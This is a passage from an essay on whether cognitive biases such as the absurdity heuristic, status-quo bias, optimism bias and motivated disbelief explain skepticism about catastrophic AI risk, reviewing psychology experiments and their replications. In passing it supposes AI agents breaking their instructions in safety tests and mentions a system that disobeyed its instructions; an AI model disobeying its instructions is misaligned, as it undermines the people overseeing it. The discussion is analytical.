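People usually estimate the base rate by pointing to past alarms. The blogger algon33, in *The doomers were right*, reports that the computer scientist Yann LeCun, a prominent skeptic, has compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* goes further, arguing that because the base rate of human extinction is zero, any estimate of the threat from technology should start from zero. Taken literally, this would make evidence useless, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero. A skeptic can fix the argument by starting from a very small probability, but then has to specify how small.

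Alexander replies to the coffee comparison in *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). He argues that one failed alarm proves only that alarms can fail, which everybody knew. By the same reasoning, AI must be a fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. If coffee is meant to represent a long list of false alarms, he can answer with a list of dangers that people took too lightly, including tobacco, leaded gasoline and OxyContin. A base rate would require counting both kinds of case without choosing them for their outcome, and Alexander doubts that anyone has done this or perhaps ever could. He also finds coffee a doubtful example of a false alarm, because kings feared that coffeehouses would breed revolution, and people did organize in them before the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

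The track record of past alarms also depends on which ones are counted. Every prediction of human extinction so far has failed, but many of the alarms that skeptics cite, such as overpopulation and global cooling, were not predictions of extinction. A skeptic who includes them to lengthen the list of failures should also include warnings of lesser disasters that came true.

### Rutherford's moonshine

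Risk believers have a favorite anecdote of their own. In a September 1933 speech, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called hopes of using atomic energy "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, read a report of the speech in London and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the principle behind the atomic bomb. Alexander recalls Stuart Russell saying that the two events were less than twenty-four hours apart, but the BBC's *The man who dreamed of the atom bomb* (2013) puts Szilard's idea in early October, about two weeks after the newspaper report.

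Rutherford was more careful in the speech than the anecdote suggests. According to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), he was speaking of what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". He also had a calculation to support his view. A proton that split a lithium nucleus released about 17 million electron volts, but only one proton in 100 million succeeded. If each proton carried one million electron volts, the experimenter would put in about six million times as much energy as came out.

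Newspapers were less careful than Rutherford. An Associated Press story ran under the headline "Atom-Powered World Absurd, Scientists Told". In New Zealand, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) dropped his qualification and reported that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. In 1936 Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to produce them with little energy. He was right about the methods he had in 1933, but readers who concluded that no method would ever work were wrong, and the discovery of fission at the end of 1938 showed how one might. Rutherford disliked science fiction, and in 1914 he had cast doubt on the atomic bombs in an H. G. Wells novel. A sense of the absurd may therefore have contributed to his doubts, but his calculation was enough to justify what he said in 1933.

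The same field also produced a scare that an atomic reaction could destroy the planet, but many nuclear explosions have since taken place without doing so. In 1903 Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford, called the earth a storehouse of explosives that might be waiting for a detonator. Rutherford playfully suggested that a wave of atomic disintegration might turn the globe into helium. By 1922 the physicist Francis Aston was discussing whether an experiment could detonate all the water on Earth. He thought the chance too remote to take seriously, and compared a newspaper that wanted such research suppressed to apelike ancestors who had grumbled about fire.

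Both ideas involved releasing the energy of the atom, and both sounded fantastic. The physicist Robert Millikan dismissed them together, convinced that the Creator had made the world foolproof and that man was "powerless to do any titanic physical damage". He was right that nobody would blow up the globe, but hydrogen bombs proved him wrong about the rest. He could not separate the two ideas by how absurd they seemed, and doing so took measurements and experiments.

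Words such as "absurd" can also hide how much risk a person thinks there is. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* tells how the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi about chain reactions, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" When pressed, Fermi said he meant a remote possibility, which he then put at 10%, a chance Rabi did not consider remote.

### Alarm that a skeptic can see coming

Carlsmith noticed that his feelings about AI changed when he saw things he had already expected. A 2023 paper described a small simulated world where 25 AI characters held a Valentine's Day party. Reading it made him feel more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation. But a year earlier he would have said that such an experiment was very likely to happen, so it should hardly have changed his view.

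He argues that a skeptic should allow for this kind of reaction ahead of time. Suppose a woman puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1%. She also thinks there is an even chance that she will soon see evidence, perhaps a very impressive new system, that would properly take her to 10%. If she doesn't see it, her estimate can't fall below zero. Her expected later estimate is therefore at least

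(0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 0%) = 5%

A coherent person's present estimate equals the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Her estimate should be at least 5%, so 1% is incoherent. In general, nobody should think there is more than a one-in-*x* chance that their estimate will grow to *x* times its current size. If her estimate is 1%, she can give at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%.

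This applies to people who are waiting for the idea to become respectable. Carlsmith imagines someone who puts the risk below one in 1,000 until a paper appears in *Nature*. If there is a 10% chance of such a paper, and it would raise his estimate above 1%, his estimate should already be above one in 1,000. Carlsmith had made a similar mistake. In 2021 he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. These figures implied a risk of about 8% if people did build it, but he expected to be far more frightened than that once it existed. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

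The argument does not establish that the woman should move to 5%, because she could instead decide that the evidence is less likely than she thought, or that it would not justify going to 10%. It also does not count against a skeptic who expects to see impressive machines and stay at 1%, provided he really would. The same reasoning applies to people who are nearly certain of doom, so someone at 99.99% must think there is less than a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

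Deferring to an expected later reaction also fails when a person has good reason to distrust that reaction. A woman with a phobia of flying may know that a crash will seem much more likely to her once she is on board, but she should not adopt that estimate at home. An AI skeptic could likewise expect a machine with a charming human face to frighten him without giving him any new information. Carlsmith calls this a matter of judgment, and he trusts his future self more because it will have more information.

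It can be rational to expect one's worry to grow. Carlsmith borrows an example from Grace about a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill him, so his risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, he will see a sign to that effect a mile downstream. He expects to see no sign, which would raise his estimate to 10%. A skeptic who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe may be in the same position as the AI gets closer. He can expect his estimate to rise slightly, but not to jump to 50%.

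Finally, the rule assumes that people have settled probabilities. Carlsmith imagines someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10⁵⁰, then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. Her estimate has grown ten-billion-fold without any evidence, but this only shows that she made up the first number on the spot. Many people's 1% for AI catastrophe may be no better thought out. Carlsmith advises people who notice this to say "oops" and look for a better number, without worrying about consistency with the old one.

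### After the company heads spoke

In 2007 Yudkowsky listed thinking machines alongside unscrambling eggs as things that seem absurd. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Nobody can now say that only outsiders worry about this risk. That claim was already false before the statement, since a commenter on Krueger's post recalls a 2016 list that included Shane Legg of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, but a casual reader could easily have missed it.

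If people had doubted the idea mainly because it seemed strange, those who knew about these statements should have become noticeably less doubtful, unless they distrusted the speakers. The AI Impacts surveys don't show whether researchers became less doubtful, because the median answer was 5% or 10% depending on how the question was worded. But people do not usually assign probabilities that high to something they consider absurd, so the absurdity heuristic is a poor explanation of the typical researcher's doubt. The heuristic may still explain some of the answers near zero, particularly from people who have never looked into the subject.

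The feeling that AI risk is unreal may outlast outright dismissals of it. Carlsmith worked on the risk for years among people who took it seriously, and many of them, like him, were convinced without being viscerally worried. Reading about a signed statement in a newspaper is unlikely to make the risk feel more real than those years did. The absurdity heuristic may therefore now better explain why people who grant a 10% risk act as if it were zero than why others put it at 1%.

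## Status-quo bias and optimism bias

Risk believers accuse skeptics of both status-quo bias and optimism bias. Status-quo bias is a preference for the present state of affairs because it is the present one. It may explain why someone who grants a 10% risk of catastrophe wants nothing done about it. Optimism bias would also make a person comfortable, but by affecting what they expect rather than what they want.

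### Inherited portfolios

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) ran the first controlled experiments on status-quo bias, reported in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*. They gave questionnaires to 486 students, most of them studying for business degrees. In one question, students had inherited money from a great-uncle and had to choose whether to invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some students read only that they had inherited a large sum, while others read that the great-uncle had already put much of it into one of the four and that switching would cost almost nothing in taxes and fees.

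When the money was not yet invested, 32% of students chose municipal bonds. When it was already in the bonds, 47% left it there, and when it was invested elsewhere, only 21% moved it to the bonds. The groups were small (the 47% is nine of 19 students), but most of the options in the questionnaire showed the same pattern.

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, judged the original samples too small and reran four of the questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans. They found the bias in the questions about a safety budget, the inherited portfolio and job offers, but little or none when people chose the color of a car. A buyer can change the color for free and knows what he will get, whereas someone changing jobs may expect drawbacks that the question didn't mention. Some of the preference for the status quo may therefore be sensible, although Xiao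 and colleagues doubt that such reasons explain all of it.

None of these questions required a prediction. The portfolio question included the odds for the moderate-risk shares, which had a 50% chance of rising by 30%, a 20% chance of staying level and a 30% chance of falling by 20%. In another of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments, students leased aircraft for an airline for two years, with a forecast of business conditions for each year and no charge for changing the fleet. Of the 23 students given a bad forecast for the first year, 43% leased the large fleet. Of the 28 given a good forecast for the first year and the same bad one for the second, 57% leased the large fleet in the second year. With so few students the gap could be chance, but it fits the wider pattern. Both groups had the same forecast for the bad year, so the students' earlier decisions seem to have changed how they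 responded to it.

People who believe in the risk usually accuse skeptics of predicting wrongly, but these experiments do not show that people who like the present expect it to last. Someone can love their village and still expect a new reservoir to flood it. The charge of status-quo bias fits better when a skeptic accepts that the risk is real but opposes doing anything about it.

### The reversal test

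In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to detect status-quo bias in people's judgments about policy. Their main example is a safe technology for raising human intelligence, which many people think would do more harm than good. The test has four steps.

1. Take something that varies by degrees, and a proposed change to it that a person thinks would make things worse.
2. Ask whether a change in the opposite direction would also make things worse.
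3. If the person says yes, ask why the present level is better than the levels on either side.
4. If he has no good answer, suspect status-quo bias.

Most people who object to making humanity more intelligent would also object to making it less intelligent. This commits them to the view that present intelligence is a local optimum, where any small change would make things worse. Few levels are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were.

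AI development can also go faster or slower by degrees. Suppose a senator opposes slowing it by 10% because new medicines would come later. If she would welcome speeding it up by 10%, she passes the test, since she isn't favoring today's pace just because it is the current one. If she would oppose that too, she has to explain why the best pace is the one that chip supplies, budgets and competition have produced.

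She may be able to answer the test by pointing to the cost of slowing AI, which would require new laws and people to enforce them. Bostrom and Ord accept that the cost of a change can outweigh its benefits, as it might if the United States went metric. She could also argue that a slowdown would hand the lead to less careful developers. Uncertainty alone would not answer the test, because a change may turn out better than expected as well as worse. Clarke (2016), a philosopher, argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked another way to answer the test, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think.

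Bostrom and Ord add a second test that accounts for the drawbacks of change itself. Suppose a glut of chips threatens to speed up AI development, and the senator supports limits on companies to keep the pace where it is. Years later the glut ends, and keeping the limits would make development slower than it is today. If she would keep them, she has accepted the slower pace and its drawbacks, and she needs a reason for opposing similar limits now. If she would lift them, the test has not shown that she is biased.

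Bostrom and Ord concede that both tests are less conclusive for very large changes, because the best level is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one. Opposing both a total halt to AI development and a tenfold acceleration is therefore only weak evidence of status-quo bias.

The reversal test can't reveal bias in a probability estimate. A skeptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% thinks that 1% is too low and 5% too high. This resembles the pattern that the test treats as a sign of bias, but anyone who gives an estimate thinks the numbers on either side are less accurate, including a believer who says 60%. The test is better suited to the claim that AI is advancing at the best pace, because market forces would settle on that pace only by coincidence, whereas people choose the estimate they consider most accurate.

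Status-quo bias can also favor caution. Bostrom and Ord aimed their test at people who oppose a new technology, and someone attached to the world as it is has an obvious motive to oppose superintelligence. They point out that "status quo" can mean either the present level of something or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. The two differ for AI, because companies will go on building more powerful systems unless someone stops them. A preference for the status quo could therefore lead one person to oppose regulation and another to demand a ban.

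### Comparisons with classmates

Optimism bias concerns predictions, so it may better explain low estimates of risk. The classic evidence is Neil Weinstein's *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), in which 258 college students compared their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. Overall, they rated themselves more likely than average to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. This looks like a mistake, because a group's chances cannot, on average, be better than its own average.

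In 2011 the psychologists Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued that such results can arise without any mistake. Suppose that five students in 100 will get a disease and that each student knows whether he will be one of them. The average chance is 5%. Researchers usually ask for a comparison on a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely). The 95 healthy students are only a little below average, so each answers −1. The other five are far above it, but can go no higher than +3. The average answer is

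(95 × (−1) + 5 × 3) / 100 = −0.8

The group looks optimistic even though every student is right. The same arithmetic would make a perfectly informed group look pessimistic about a rare *good* event.

*Unrealistic comparative optimism* describes a test of this account with 102 women at Cardiff University. According to the table in its *Correction* (2017), the women rated themselves above average for owning a home (1.28 on a scale from −5 to +5), which they thought happened to about 72% of people. They rated themselves below average for living past 90 (−0.45), which they thought happened to about 23%. If they had simply expected good things for themselves, both scores should have been positive. The results don't fit the account perfectly, since the women rated themselves close to average for visiting the Amazon rainforest, which they thought was even rarer.

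People may also make a real mistake unrelated to hope. *Egocentrism and focalism unrealistic optimism and pessimism* suggests that they think hard about their own chances and too little about everyone else's. For example, they know that they will probably own a home but forget that most other people will too. Defenders of Weinstein's finding reply that the statistical criticism applies mainly to comparisons averaged over a group, and that researchers can show unrealistic optimism in other ways.

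### Good news and bad news

Tali Sharot's belief-updating task measures how people revise their own estimates, rather than how they compare themselves with classmates. In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (Sharot, Korn and Dolan, 2011), participants estimated their chances of suffering misfortunes such as illness or crime. They then saw how often each one happens to people like them, and estimated their own chances again. Someone who says 40% and learns that the average is 30% has received good news, while someone who says 20% has received bad news. Both were wrong by ten points, so other things being equal they should revise by about the same amount. But participants revised more after good news, and 79% of them showed this asymmetry.

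*Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017) reports a later version with 142 people and everyday events in the coming month, such as an argument with a relative. For unpleasant events, participants changed their estimates by an average of 10.7 percentage points after good news and 6.6 after bad news. For pleasant events, the averages were much closer, at 8.7 and 7.8 points. Garrett and Sharot excluded volunteers who showed signs of depression, so the results may not hold for everyone.

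Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argue that the method is unsound. They found no evidence of optimistic updating in their five experiments and think no robust test for it exists yet. One of their objections is that experimenters can mistake good news for bad. Suppose a man thinks his own chance of being robbed is 10% and other people's is 40%. If he learns that the average is 30%, he has learned that robbery is rarer than he thought, but experimenters using this method would count it as bad news because 30% is higher than his estimate for himself. Garrett and Sharot reply that two earlier studies asked participants for both estimates, sorted the news accordingly and still found optimistic updating.

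Shah and colleagues also simulated people who follow Bayes' rule perfectly, and these simulated people appeared optimistic. Garrett and Sharot object that the simulation gave 93% of the simulated people reasons to think themselves safer than average, which was not typical of the real participants. When Garrett and Sharot compared real answers with what Bayes' rule required, people fell further short of the required change after bad news than after good. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* similarly reports that participants updated their beliefs less after bad news than after good, when they should have updated more.

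The sharpest disagreement is about pleasant events, for which Shah and colleagues found pessimism. Garrett and Sharot attribute this result to the events Shah and colleagues chose, most of which were uncommon. If an event's true likelihood is 10%, someone who guessed too high may be off by 60 points, but someone who guessed too low can't be off by more than ten. When the event is pleasant, a guess that was too high means bad news, so bad news leaves more room for revision. Garrett and Sharot simulated random guesses using the figures for these events, and the results looked optimistic about unpleasant events and pessimistic about pleasant ones. The simulation accounts for the finding, but it also confirms the critics' broader point that the task can show bias where there is none.

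Later work has not settled the matter. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* questions much of the evidence and concludes that people commonly revise their beliefs too little. On the other side, *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* reports failing to reproduce the asymmetry for events that are neither good nor bad, where hope could not have caused it. Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* suggested that the two camps run an experiment together. For now, the asymmetry is probably real, at least for unpleasant events, but it is small and depends a good deal on the method.

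A bias of that size would explain only a little of a skeptic's doubt. Suppose he puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and sees evidence that should raise his estimate to 10%. If optimism reduced the increase in the proportion Garrett and Sharot found for unpleasant events (6.6 to 10.7), he would still reach about 6.6%. The shortfall could add up over many pieces of bad news, but each piece would still raise his estimate.

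### One's own future and everyone's

The students in Weinstein's study thought they would fare better than their classmates, but human extinction would kill everyone. Optimism bias can explain a low estimate of extinction risk only if it extends to outcomes that people share, and the evidence that it does is weak.

*How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk and Population Base Rates?* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014) examined how participants revised their beliefs about risks to themselves and to the population. Participants seemed to favor good news in both cases, but their prior beliefs could explain this asymmetry for population risks, though not for personal risks. Sharot's laboratory, which has defended the existence of this bias more than anyone, therefore found firm evidence of it only for personal risks.

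The best evidence for a collective version of optimism bias concerns climate change. In *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change longitudinally predicts low pro-environmental behaviour*, participants judged the likelihood of 20 harmful consequences of warming, read the scientific projection for each and judged again. The researchers report that participants showed an optimistic bias, and that it predicted who would later do less for the environment. Climate change is much closer to AI risk than robbery is, although no projection of an AI catastrophe has comparable scientific backing.

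Many people are gloomy about their country's future. *Chinese anticipate their country's future to be as bright as their personal future* summarizes studies from the United States, Canada, France, Britain and Turkey in which people expected mostly pleasant events in their own lives but mostly unpleasant ones for their country. China is an exception. *Understanding Collective Discontents* describes the same split in the Netherlands, where 82% of people said they were happy with their own lives and about three-quarters thought society was moving in the wrong direction. Those answers are mainly about the present, so they are weaker evidence about forecasts.

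*Public perceptions of health and economic impacts during COVID-19* reports that 66% of surveyed Americans, Britons and Germans thought the pandemic had hurt them less economically than it had hurt their country, while only 15.9% thought their country had suffered less than the world. The 66% may well have been right, because a recession does much of its damage to the minority who lose their jobs or businesses. Either way, few people were as hopeful about their country as about themselves.

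If ordinary people are pessimistic about society, they should be more inclined to believe in a catastrophe, which is a problem for anyone who attributes skepticism to a general human optimism bias. It doesn't follow that people overestimate the risk from AI, because someone who expects their country to decline may never have considered human extinction. AI researchers may also be more optimistic about technology than the public is.

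### A careful version of the charge

In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Critch drafted a list of biases that he thought would impair judgments of AI risk. Many experiments on cognitive bias had already failed to replicate, so he picked effects that had held up. He cited reviews of the evidence for several of them, including a review of 53 experiments on the illusion of control, people's tendency to overrate their chance of success, and one of 208 experiments on the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like what they see often. A prospective coauthor asked him to leave the list out of the paper they were planning, fearing that AI researchers would not know the psychology.

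Critch directed the charge at developers who must rely on intuition because there is no established science for judging whether a system is safe. He suggested that seeing a system every day might make them trust it. He also acknowledged that people's poor sense of scale could lead them to overestimate a danger as well as underestimate it.

His case for optimism bias is less convincing. He defined the bias as people's belief that they are less at risk than their peers. He argued that it applies squarely because a disaster would kill the developers themselves, but the same disaster would kill their peers. The bias better fits his other suggestion, that developers may think their own system is safer than other companies' systems. A developer could make that mistake and still think the total risk from AI is very high.

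### How optimism would show in a skeptic's estimates

A person may give a low probability of catastrophe simply because he doubts that AI will be very powerful. One way to check for optimism is to ask him about a benefit that would also require powerful AI. The table gives invented answers from three people.

| Person | Chance that AI will cure most cancers | Chance that AI will cause a catastrophe | Possible explanation |
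|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5% | 1% | She doubts that AI will be very powerful |
| Ben | 70% | 1% | He is optimistic, or has reasons to think people can control powerful AI |
| Clara | 70% | 25% | She expects powerful AI and doubts that people can control it |

Optimism explains Anna's answers poorly, since she also expects little good from AI. Ben's answers fit the charge of optimism bias, but he could give the same answers if he had a sound argument that AI will be easy to control.

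An updating experiment could help tell which it is. Ben would estimate, for example, how often AI agents broke their instructions in each of a series of safety tests, then see the real figures and estimate the rates for the next round. These rates would work better than the probability of extinction, because someone who starts at 1% can't come down by more than one point. The experimenter would divide each revision by the size of Ben's error, as the climate researchers did. Ben would have moved 80% of the way if he went from 30% to 22% on learning that the true rate was 20%, but only 40% of the way if he went from 10% to 14% on learning that another rate was also 20%. If skeptics consistently moved further after good news than after bad, and the gap was wider than among believers, that would be evidence for the charge.

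Ben might still be favoring news that agrees with him rather than news that is pleasant. The experimenter could separate these explanations by showing Anna, who doubts that AI can do much, that AI had done better in medical trials than she guessed. This is good news that contradicts her view, so she should accept it readily if optimism drives her skepticism and resist it if she is defending her belief that AI is weak.

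## Fear of the conclusion and motivated disbelief

Believers in catastrophic AI risk accuse skeptics of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach. They say human extinction is unbearable to contemplate, so people persuade themselves that AI won't cause it. This differs from general optimism, since a person who is gloomy about most things can still reject one particular claim because it is too frightening to accept.

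If a skeptic doubts catastrophic AI risk out of dread, that doubt is very weak evidence against the risk, because the horror of an outcome is no evidence about its probability. Anyone who makes this charge still has to show that dread makes people doubt, since it could also make them worry or avoid the topic.

### Heads in the sand

Turing made this charge in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. The paper asked whether machines can think and answered a series of objections. One was the "Heads in the Sand" objection, that "the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that they can't. Turing thought that people seldom said this so openly but that it affected most of those who considered the question. He wrote that people like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and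 preferably *necessarily* superior, because then they can't lose their commanding position. He expected intellectuals to feel this strongly, since they value thinking more than others do. He didn't consider the objection substantial enough to refute, and wrote that consolation would be more appropriate, perhaps in the transmigration of souls.

Turing connected this feeling with the popularity of religious objections to thinking machines, but he answered those objections separately. He also gave an explanation for doubt that did not involve fear. A man who has seen thousands of machines, each ugly and useful for only one narrow purpose, naturally concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing compared him to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Both have seen too little of the world, but they are reasoning from evidence, and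 more evidence could correct them.

Turing described a fear of losing rank, which would explain why someone thinks intelligent machines are impossible. Few researchers in the Cybernews poll held that view. The modern charge is that skeptics' fear of death motivates their disbelief, and it is aimed mainly at people who think a catastrophe is very unlikely.

### Four reactions to a dreadful idea

PauseAI says that people cope with bad news through denial and compartmentalization, or keeping a troubling belief apart from the rest of their thinking. It adds that people may consider extinction rationally without feeling it, and that most of those who learn about the risk carry on with their days as before. Denial, compartmentalization, a lack of feeling and unchanged behavior are different reactions.

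- A shopkeeper reads the argument, finds the conclusion horrible and decides that it must be wrong.
- A nurse sees the headline and turns the page.
- A teacher accepts that the risk is 10% and doesn't think about it again.
- An accountant accepts that the risk is 10%, thinks about it often and feels nothing.

Only the shopkeeper's reaction is skepticism. The teacher and the accountant would both answer 10% in a survey, and the nurse keeps whatever opinion she had before. If she was already a skeptic, avoiding the subject will protect her doubt from contrary evidence, but it did not create the doubt. A believer who avoids reassuring articles protects his worry in the same way.

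*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, tend to be optimistic about their health and reluctant to take the test that would settle the matter. Similar avoidance may happen with AI. PauseAI quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field who was slow to accept the danger, as saying "I didn't want to think too much about it". But Bengio was explaining a view he had already given up, and he also mentioned motives other than fear of dying, namely his ego and the difficulty of accepting that decades of his own work might be dangerous.

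The teacher's inattention may even be reasonable. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, built an economic model in which acknowledging the risk of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it. New births can make up for individual deaths in a family, but not for the extinction of the species. If a family's size is constant and extinction has the same probability *M* every year, the family should multiply the value of any benefit *t* years away by the chance that anyone will be left to enjoy it:

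(1 − *M*)ᵗ

If the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1%, a benefit 30 years away keeps 97% of its value, but if the risk is 2%, it keeps only 55%. So a family that takes extinction more seriously has less reason to make sacrifices for the distant future, even ones that would make extinction less likely. The model is purely theoretical, and someone who expects a single dangerous decade rather than a constant yearly risk would have a better reason to invest in getting through it. Still, an accuser can't infer from a person's inaction that he doesn't believe in the danger.

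### Building a case for comfort

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave an influential account of motivated reasoning in 1990. According to a summary that Yudkowsky quotes in his chapter on cognitive biases, people who want to reach a conclusion still need a respectable argument for it, so they try to construct a case that would convince an impartial audience. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich observed that people ask whether the evidence *compels* them to accept an unwelcome conclusion, but only whether it *allows* them to accept a welcome one.

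A skeptic who dreads extinction might set a much higher standard for bad news than for good news, even if each question he asks is sensible. When he reads about an AI system that disobeyed its instructions, he might ask whether this proves that more powerful systems will disobey too, which it doesn't. When he reads about a safety method that worked, he might ask only whether it could work on more powerful systems, which it could.

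Expertise may not protect people from motivated disbelief. Yudkowsky describes experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge in which students read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The students judged arguments they disagreed with more harshly, and those who knew most about politics were more biased, apparently because they could think of more counterarguments. An AI researcher may likewise be better than a layman at finding faults in a conclusion she fears. The same may be true of a researcher who believes in the risk and has built her life around it.

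Kunda's account also makes the charge harder to use in a debate. If motivated skeptics produce respectable arguments, having arguments doesn't distinguish them from unmotivated skeptics, so an onlooker has to check whether the arguments are good. Yudkowsky suspects that the unpleasantness of extinction may drive people to look harder for reasons it won't happen than for reasons it will. But he advises anyone who makes such a charge to refute the other person's factual errors first, and asks, "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?"

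### Shocks and losses

Engelmann and colleagues tested whether a threat changes what people think they see. In their first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam watched a striped pattern flash on a screen for 150 milliseconds and reported whether it leaned left or right. In each round, one direction was dangerous. If the pattern leaned that way, participants had a one-in-three chance of receiving an electric shock in the next few seconds, whatever they answered. The experimenters rewarded accuracy, so participants did best by reporting what they saw. They were right about 72.3% of the safe patterns and 68.6% of the dangerous ones.

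In three further experiments, participants risked losing money instead. The gaps in accuracy were 17, 4.4 and 8.5 percentage points. Across all four experiments, which had 1,114 participants, average accuracy was 78.1% for safe patterns and 69.8% for dangerous ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the threat reduced participants' advantage over chance by nearly a third.

Earlier laboratory studies produced mixed results. A 2007 meta-analysis found that people's predictions were wishful but their stated probabilities were not, which matters here because skeptics often state probabilities. Engelmann and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments in economics offered gains. In a fifth experiment, with 600 participants, they described the same kind of outcome as either a loss or a gain. Participants again showed wishful thinking about losses but were somewhat pessimistic about gains, which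 suggests that threats affect judgment differently from prizes.

Some of the results support the charge against AI skeptics. Wishful thinking was stronger when the pattern was hard to read. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and about 2.5 for the others. The evidence about an AI catastrophe is also hard to read. People who reported more anxiety showed more wishful thinking. Larger rewards for accuracy made no difference when the pattern was shown only briefly. They reduced wishful thinking in a task where people had up to 40 seconds to count colored dots, but only among participants who took the opportunity to work harder.

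The size of the threat seems to matter less than the charge requires. Engelmann and colleagues derived their predictions from a model in which a person balances the comfort of a pleasant belief against the cost of being wrong. The amount of wishful thinking, *W*, is

*W* = 2*σqZ* / (*M* + 2*λ*)

Here *σ* is how much the person suffers from anticipation, *q* is the probability of harm if the bad pattern appeared, and *Z* is how bad the harm would be. *M* is now the reward for accuracy, and *λ* is how hard it is to deceive oneself, which increases with the clarity of the evidence. In the model, doubling the harm doubles the wishful thinking, so the prospect of extinction should produce an enormous amount. But when the experimenters raised the possible loss from £0.10 to £5, average anxiety rose from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, while wishful thinking rose by only 2.7 points, an increase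 that could easily be chance. People might respond quite differently to extinction, which no experiment can impose as a penalty, but so far these experiments give little support to the claim that people deny extinction *because* it is the worst thing that could happen.

A person's testimony would also keep most of its value as evidence despite the overall effect. Suppose an onlooker thinks there is a 20% chance that a pattern is dangerous, and a participant with the average accuracy rates says that it is safe. Such a participant calls 78.1% of safe patterns safe, but also 30.2% of dangerous ones. His answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 in favor of safety, and it lowers the onlooker's estimate to 8.8%. If he had been equally accurate on both kinds of pattern, at about 74%, the ratio would have been 2.8 and the estimate would have fallen to 8.1%. The onlooker should therefore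 adjust only slightly for the participant's wishful thinking.

The comparison is only an illustration, since Engelmann and colleagues warn that their effect sizes probably won't predict those in any particular application. Judging the future of AI also takes far longer than glancing at a striped pattern, which gives people more time to deceive themselves and to notice that they are doing it.

### Reminders of death

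Other versions of the charge rest on terror management theory, which psychologists proposed in 1986. According to the theory, people find it distressing to know that they will die, and they ease the distress by upholding cultural values that give life a purpose beyond survival. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend their worldview more strongly. Someone who believes in steady human progress might read a warning about AI, think of their own death and cling more firmly to that belief.

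Hundreds of published studies seemed to support the theory, and one meta-analysis found that such reminders had a large average effect of 0.82 standard deviations. But many of the studies were small. In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) note that the first experimental test had only 32 participants. They suspect that small samples and a preference for publishing positive results have inflated the estimates.

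Larger studies have found much smaller effects. Richard Klein and colleagues organized Many Labs 4, in which 21 laboratories, with more than 2,000 participants in total, repeated a well-known experiment from 1994. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. The project was also meant to test whether involving the original researchers helps a replication succeed, but it couldn't because the effect did not appear under any conditions. FORRT's *Role of consciousness and accessibility of death-related thoughts in mortality salience effects*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the attempt as failed. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* describes a reanalysis under many combinations of statistical assumptions and data-inclusion rules, most of which gave evidence against the effect. *Mortality salience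 effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failed attempts, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans, to make people more patriotic by reminding them of death.

The evidence supports one part of the theory, that a reminder of death puts death in people's minds, at least briefly. In a study by Rife and colleagues, 22 laboratories asked roughly 3,400 people to write about either their own death or dental pain, then gave them word puzzles. Those who had written about death produced more death-related words, for example by completing "COFF_ _" as "coffin". The effect was stronger when they did the puzzle immediately. The experiment did not test whether such reminders make people defend their worldview or disbelieve anything.

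Even if the rest of the theory were true, it would poorly support the charge that skeptics are in denial, because it predicts that people reminded of death will defend the values they already have. Under the theory, someone who has always distrusted technology would respond to a warning about AI by distrusting technology more.

### Calm about the end of the world

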